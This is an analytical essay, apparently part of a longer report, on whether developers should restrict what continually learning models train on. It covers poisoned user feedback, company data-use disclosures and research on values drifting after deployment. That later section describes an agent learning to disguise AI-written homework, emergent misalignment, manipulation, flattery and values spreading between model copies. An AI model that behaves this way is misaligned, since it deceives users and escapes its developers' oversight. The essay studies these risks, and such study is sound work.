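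An invited random panel, like Hotmail's, should represent users much better than a small team does. If a group makes up 2% of users, a team of 20 people drawn at random would have no members from that group about two-thirds of the time, and a team hired in one city might never have any. A random panel of 500 would have ten on average. People who accept an invitation may still differ from those who ignore it, so the developer would need to check for that.

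Being on the panel doesn't give a minority much influence, though. If the developer pools all the ratings, the other 490 members will outvote those ten wherever they disagree. The developer could give the ten members' ratings more weight, but then has to decide which groups deserve extra weight and how much. Checks that remove raters for disagreeing with the majority could leave the group with no influence.

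Personalization methods can leave the same people out. Shenfeld and colleagues' method describes each user as a mixture of functions learned from earlier raters. If those raters never differed over, say, how formally to address an older person in Korean, the method may have no function for that preference. The system might then be unable to represent what a new user who cares about this wants, even after they answer all 20 questions.

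A panel is more useful if several members judge the same answer, because the developer can then see where people agree, as Chang and colleagues could with near-identical emails. Answers that nearly everyone likes or dislikes can train the shared model. Where opinion is split, the developer can leave the choice to personal settings, much as Cloudmark did with contested newsletters. However, if ten people judge each answer, the panel can judge only a tenth as many answers.

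## Why developers disagree about the tradeoff

A restriction on what a model learns from is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let $p$ be the chance of a harmful update in a given period without the restriction, and $q$ the chance with it. $H$ is the harm from such an update, including the cost of repair, and $G$ is the value lost because the model learns more slowly or adapts less to each user. Restriction pays when

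$$(p-q)\times H>G.$$

No developer appears to have published estimates of these quantities. The examples below therefore use invented numbers, each covering one month, for three imaginary products:

- The maker of a coding assistant would replace updates every few hours with one reviewed update a week.
- The maker of a consumer chatbot would stop training on everybody's ratings and use an invited panel.
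- The maker of a medical assistant for doctors would train only on examples that a clinician has approved.

| Product (invented numbers) | $p$ | $q$ | $H$ | $(p-q)\times H$ | $G$ | Does restriction pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 10% | 4% | €1 million | €60,000 | €200,000 | No |
| Consumer chatbot | 5% | 3% | €50 million | €1 million | €2 million | No |
| Medical assistant | 2% | 0.5% | €100 million | €1.5 million | €300,000 | Yes |

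The coding company's decision depends mostly on $G$. If weekly updates were almost as good as five-hourly ones, and $G$ were €50,000, the restriction would pay for itself. Cursor's published results don't establish how much the faster cycle is worth.

For the chatbot, developers would disagree about $q$. The panel would have to cut the monthly risk from 3% to below 1% to justify losing €2 million. A panel limits bots well but does nothing about flattery that its honest members enjoy, so its value depends on which kind of bad update is more likely.

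The medical company should restrict what its model learns from because $H$ is large. The clinicians' approval would be worthwhile unless $H$ fell below €20 million. $G$ is small in this example, assuming the company can add new drug warnings to a searchable collection without retraining the model.

A developer considering a second restriction has to judge its benefit against the risk that remains after the first. Once the panel has cut the chatbot's risk to 3%, a perfect review of every update could prevent at most €1.5 million of expected harm a month.

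### Disagreements about facts

Developers can disagree about $p$ because the evidence on attacks is mixed. Spammers corrupted the votes at a real webmail provider, but the attacks on preference tuning described earlier were researchers' experiments. One developer may expect attackers to target chatbots once it is profitable, while another may think poisoning a chatbot is too slow and uncertain to be worth the effort.

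Suppose two developers believe that a panel would prevent two-fifths of harmful updates, as in the table. For the chatbot, the panel is then worth using if $p$ is above 10%. A developer who puts $p$ at 5% will keep open feedback and one who puts it at 15% will use the panel, even if they agree about everything else.

Developers may also disagree about how soon they would notice a bad update and whether they could undo it. If a faulty chatbot does €1 million of harm a day, the harm $H$ is about €3 million if the developer withdraws it after three days and €50 million if the fault goes unnoticed for 50 days. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they might never notice a backdoor, so a developer who worries mainly about hidden faults will trust rollback less.

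More evidence could narrow both disagreements. A company could hire people to attack its feedback system, then measure how many attempts succeeded and how long its staff took to notice them.

### Differences in circumstances

Developers who agree on the facts may still be right to choose differently, because their products and users differ. If automated tests can check the outcome, as they often can for code, a company can release updates quickly and still keep $p$ fairly low, at least for faults the tests cover. A tool for 3,000 doctors with verified licences has fewer potential attackers than a free chatbot, and its developer can trace a bad rating to a person.

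The price of review also depends on who does it. Reading 10,000 ratings a day at one minute each takes 167 hours a day, which costs about €100,000 a month at €20 an hour, or €750,000 at €150 an hour for clinicians. Developers have to add these wages to $G$. If clinicians read that many ratings, the medical company would still gain from its restriction, but its monthly advantage would shrink from €1.2 million to €450,000.

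Competition raises $G$ for a company that adopts the restriction alone. Suppose €150,000 of the coding company's €200,000 comes from customers who would leave for a rival whose model improves faster. If every rival also adopted weekly review, those customers would have no reason to leave, $G$ would be €50,000, and every company would gain more from the restriction than it lost. But a company that adopted it alone would lose the full €200,000.

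*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an analysis on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, describes similar pressure from open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers expect some open models to learn in use with no limit on how far they can change. If those models were much more capable than restricted ones, commercial developers who would otherwise have held back might release something similar.

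### Who bears the risk, and who decides

The inequality doesn't specify whose losses count. Suppose the medical company would pay only €10 million of the €100 million, in refunds and legal claims, and patients would bear the rest. Restriction would then save the company an expected €150,000 a month. If the whole €300,000 of $G$ falls on the company, it loses money by restricting, even though restriction is better for everyone taken together. Better data about attacks wouldn't resolve a dispute over whether the company ought to count the patients' losses.

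Slow learning also harms people, such as a patient whose doctor gets outdated advice. Someone who thinks a developer is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent will favour more restriction than the inequality implies.

People also disagree about who should decide how a shared model behaves. If only trusted users' feedback counts, the developer has a great deal of control because it chooses those users. Open feedback gives the public more influence, but most of that influence goes to the people who rate most often.

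Companies have described several ways of making these decisions. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a written set of principles that draw partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta justified training on Europeans' public posts and conversations with its AI by saying this would help its models reflect their cultures, languages and history. A developer can combine these approaches but must still decide which prevails when they conflict.

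### What five companies disclose

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). How they do this differs in ways that affect the risk of data poisoning.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, and on tasks in its coding tool Codex, unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It doesn't train on data from business customers or developers who use its API unless they opt in.

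In November 2026, Google began rolling out separate controls for Gemini chat history and AI training worldwide, according to UA.News' *Google separates Gemini chat history and AI training settings*. Users previously had to turn off their chat history to stop Google from training on it. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones para entrenar* (2026) explains that training on text and uploads is still on by default for adults, while training on audio and video from live conversations is off. Google makes the same exception for feedback as OpenAI.

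Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its AI features. People in the EU can object to the use of their public data, but Meta's general page on training data doesn't mention an opt-out. Since December 2025, Facebook's privacy policy has also covered the prompts, responses and feedback in these interactions, which Meta uses to help personalise features and ads, according to Naidu (2025), *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

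Anthropic has new users choose during sign-up whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to make the same choice, and excluded commercial customers. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allowed training unless a user turned it off. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same rule in the policy that took effect in July 2026.

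Cursor's users choose whether to turn on Privacy Mode when they create an account, according to *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026). If Privacy Mode is off, the company may train on their code, prompts and editing actions, under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. ConductAtlas recorded the same terms in a version dated 3 September 2026. Cursor's separate privacy policy, which ConductAtlas recorded in a version dated 11 October, seems stricter. It allows training on users' inputs or the model's suggestions only if security review flags them, the user reports them or the user has explicitly agreed. The two documents are consistent only if turning Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement.

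The next table shows how often each company releases a model trained on user data and which checks on that data the company describes. It leaves out tests of the finished model.

| Company | How often | Checks on user data |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | As often as every five hours | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | Reduces the amount of personal information |
| Anthropic | Undisclosed | Removes user IDs, and filters or masks sensitive data |
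| Google | Undisclosed | Has people review a subset of chats |
| Meta | Undisclosed, but it adds data on a "rolling, ongoing basis" | Removes duplicates and low-quality content, and applies privacy and safety safeguards |

Meta's "rolling" basis describes how it collects and adds data, so it doesn't reveal how soon a conversation can affect a released model.

Google describes the closest thing to vetted data. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. An attacker's thumbs up would have much less influence if the model learned from the reviewers' answers instead of from users' ratings, but Google doesn't disclose how much of its training data reviewers see. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) also said that people and automated tools reviewed interactions with the company's AI, partly to improve its performance.

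OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the company filters spam, hate speech and adult content out of public web pages before training on them. It doesn't specify whether the company filters users' conversations the same way.

None of the five companies discloses in these documents whether it limits how many ratings one account can contribute, gives more weight to users with good records or checks for poisoning. The companies may do all of these things, and publishing the details would help attackers, so the lack of disclosure is weak evidence about what they do.

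Most of the checks developers describe protect privacy, which can conflict with protection against poisoning. Anthropic removes the user ID from feedback before using it and doesn't combine the feedback with the person's other conversations, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* A developer that no longer knows which account a rating came from can't check that account's record. It could calculate a trust score before removing the ID, but Anthropic doesn't disclose whether it does this.

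Opt-outs don't keep attackers out either, because an attacker will leave training on. If 40% of honest users turn it off, 100 poisoned ratings are mixed with 600,000 honest ones instead of a million. This probably makes little difference on popular subjects, but it could matter where honest feedback was already scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude business customers by default, whom they could most easily identify and hold to a contract. The remaining consumer data therefore comes from people who are, on average, less accountable.

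When the companies explain why they use the data, they don't say how they weigh these risks. OpenAI says the data makes its models more accurate and better at solving users' problems. Anthropic cites better coding and reasoning, and better detection of misuse. Cursor's engineers say they keep their cycle short because they need feedback on the current model, and they don't discuss poisoning. Cursor may think attacks are rare, trust its tests or value speed highly, but its policies don't show which.

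### The case for learning from everyone

Real use produces information that no curated dataset has. A developer's staff can write questions about tax law, but they can't list all the odd ways small businesses keep their accounts. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the most valuable information, including how organisations use a model and what mistakes it makes, appears only in deployment.

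Simulation can replace some of that experience. In programming, a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task on identical copies of a project. This is harder with a court case, which happens once, or a new business, which may take years to succeed or fail. A developer could train a second model to simulate the users, but Jackson and colleagues point out that this introduces its own errors.

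Supporters of restriction can reply that restricted data may also come from real use. The Hotmail panel's labels did, and batches reviewed offline can too. The argument for open learning is therefore a strong objection to training only on staff-written examples, but a much weaker one to sampling real feedback or delaying its use.

This argument still partly holds for rare subjects, because a small sample may miss them and reviewers may not know them well enough to judge. A developer could sample rare subjects more heavily and find specialists to review them, but at some point the review will cost more than the feedback is worth.

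Learning from use might also make a model safer. The LessWrong researchers suggest that if a model misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, the developer could quickly train it to respond properly, which they think might be more robust than rewriting the system prompt. But they doubt that a method for teaching a deployed model new skills would necessarily work as well for teaching it to behave.

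### One mistake for everyone

The main argument for restriction is that copies of a model share weights, so they also share mistakes. If 10,000 human advisers each have an independent 1% chance of picking up some harmful habit this year, about 100 of them will, and a client of one of those 100 who gets a second opinion has a good chance of finding out. If the 10,000 advisers are instead copies of one model with the same 1% chance, most likely none of them will pick up the habit. But if one does, they all will, and a second opinion from another copy will probably repeat the mistake.

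The expected number of bad advisers is 100 in both cases, so under the inequality the two cases are equally harmful if each bad adviser does the same damage. A developer or regulator who thinks one enormous failure is worse than many small ones with the same expected total damage will restrict learning more than the inequality implies they should.

Developers who favor open learning reply that sharing spreads corrections as widely as faults, and that delay withholds those corrections from everyone. This is a fair reply for ordinary faults, but it works less well for deliberate ones, because an attacker can choose what the model gets wrong and when to exploit it.

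### Values that change without an attacker

Some researchers fear that a model's values, meaning the goals and priorities behind its behaviour, could change during deployment even if nobody attacks it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* identifies updates that are unbounded and hard to read as the most concerning. Unbounded updates can take a model arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested. Changes to the weights are much harder to inspect or remove than notes stored as text.

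A model's values can change through the work it does. Before release, a developer can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behaviour, but a model that learns from its job after release is trained towards whatever behaviour the job rewards. The researchers compare this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales.

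They offer Wang and colleagues' simulated student as a possible early example, because the agent learned to write homework that didn't look AI-written. They also worry about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. The manipulation that emerged in Williams and colleagues' simulations is some evidence that ordinary rewards can change behaviour in this way.

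The researchers also discuss value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, some people start with ordinary moral views and come to believe that only total welfare matters. That belief might lead them to care more about animals, but an extreme version could justify killing people to end their suffering.

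A model might start to reflect on its goals when they conflict, for example when an honest answer would be unhelpful, and it could decide to rank one above the other. A model without memory loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but one that learns could keep it. The argument is quite speculative, and the researchers acknowledge that several others disagree about whether reflecting on goals would have this effect.

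Values might also spread between copies of a model that share a memory or the same weight updates. In the known cases, chatbots needed people's help, as when some personas persuaded users to share prompts that let others recreate them. Shared memory would remove that need. The analysis cites Alex Mallen's argument that values which include a desire for long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because a model that holds them has a reason to pass them on to later copies, and that most such values are dangerous.

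If these researchers are right, $p$ is higher than we would estimate by counting attackers. Choosing trusted users would do little to lower it, because even an honest sales team will reward an assistant for making sales. Reviewed batches could help more. The developer could train the model a little in its intended character before each release, which the researchers suggest doing daily. Reviewers could also spot harmful examples more easily in a batch than if an attacker fed them one at a time to a continuously learning model.

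A developer can't easily recreate before release the memories a model would build up over months of work, so tests on the finished weights could still miss behaviour that appears only after long use.

The researchers hope companies won't publicly release models with unbounded, unreadable updates, and think such releases are somewhat unlikely. Without pressure from competitors, a company might keep the still-changing model mostly internal, give a few trusted partners access, and publicly release fixed copies as often as it could test them thoroughly.
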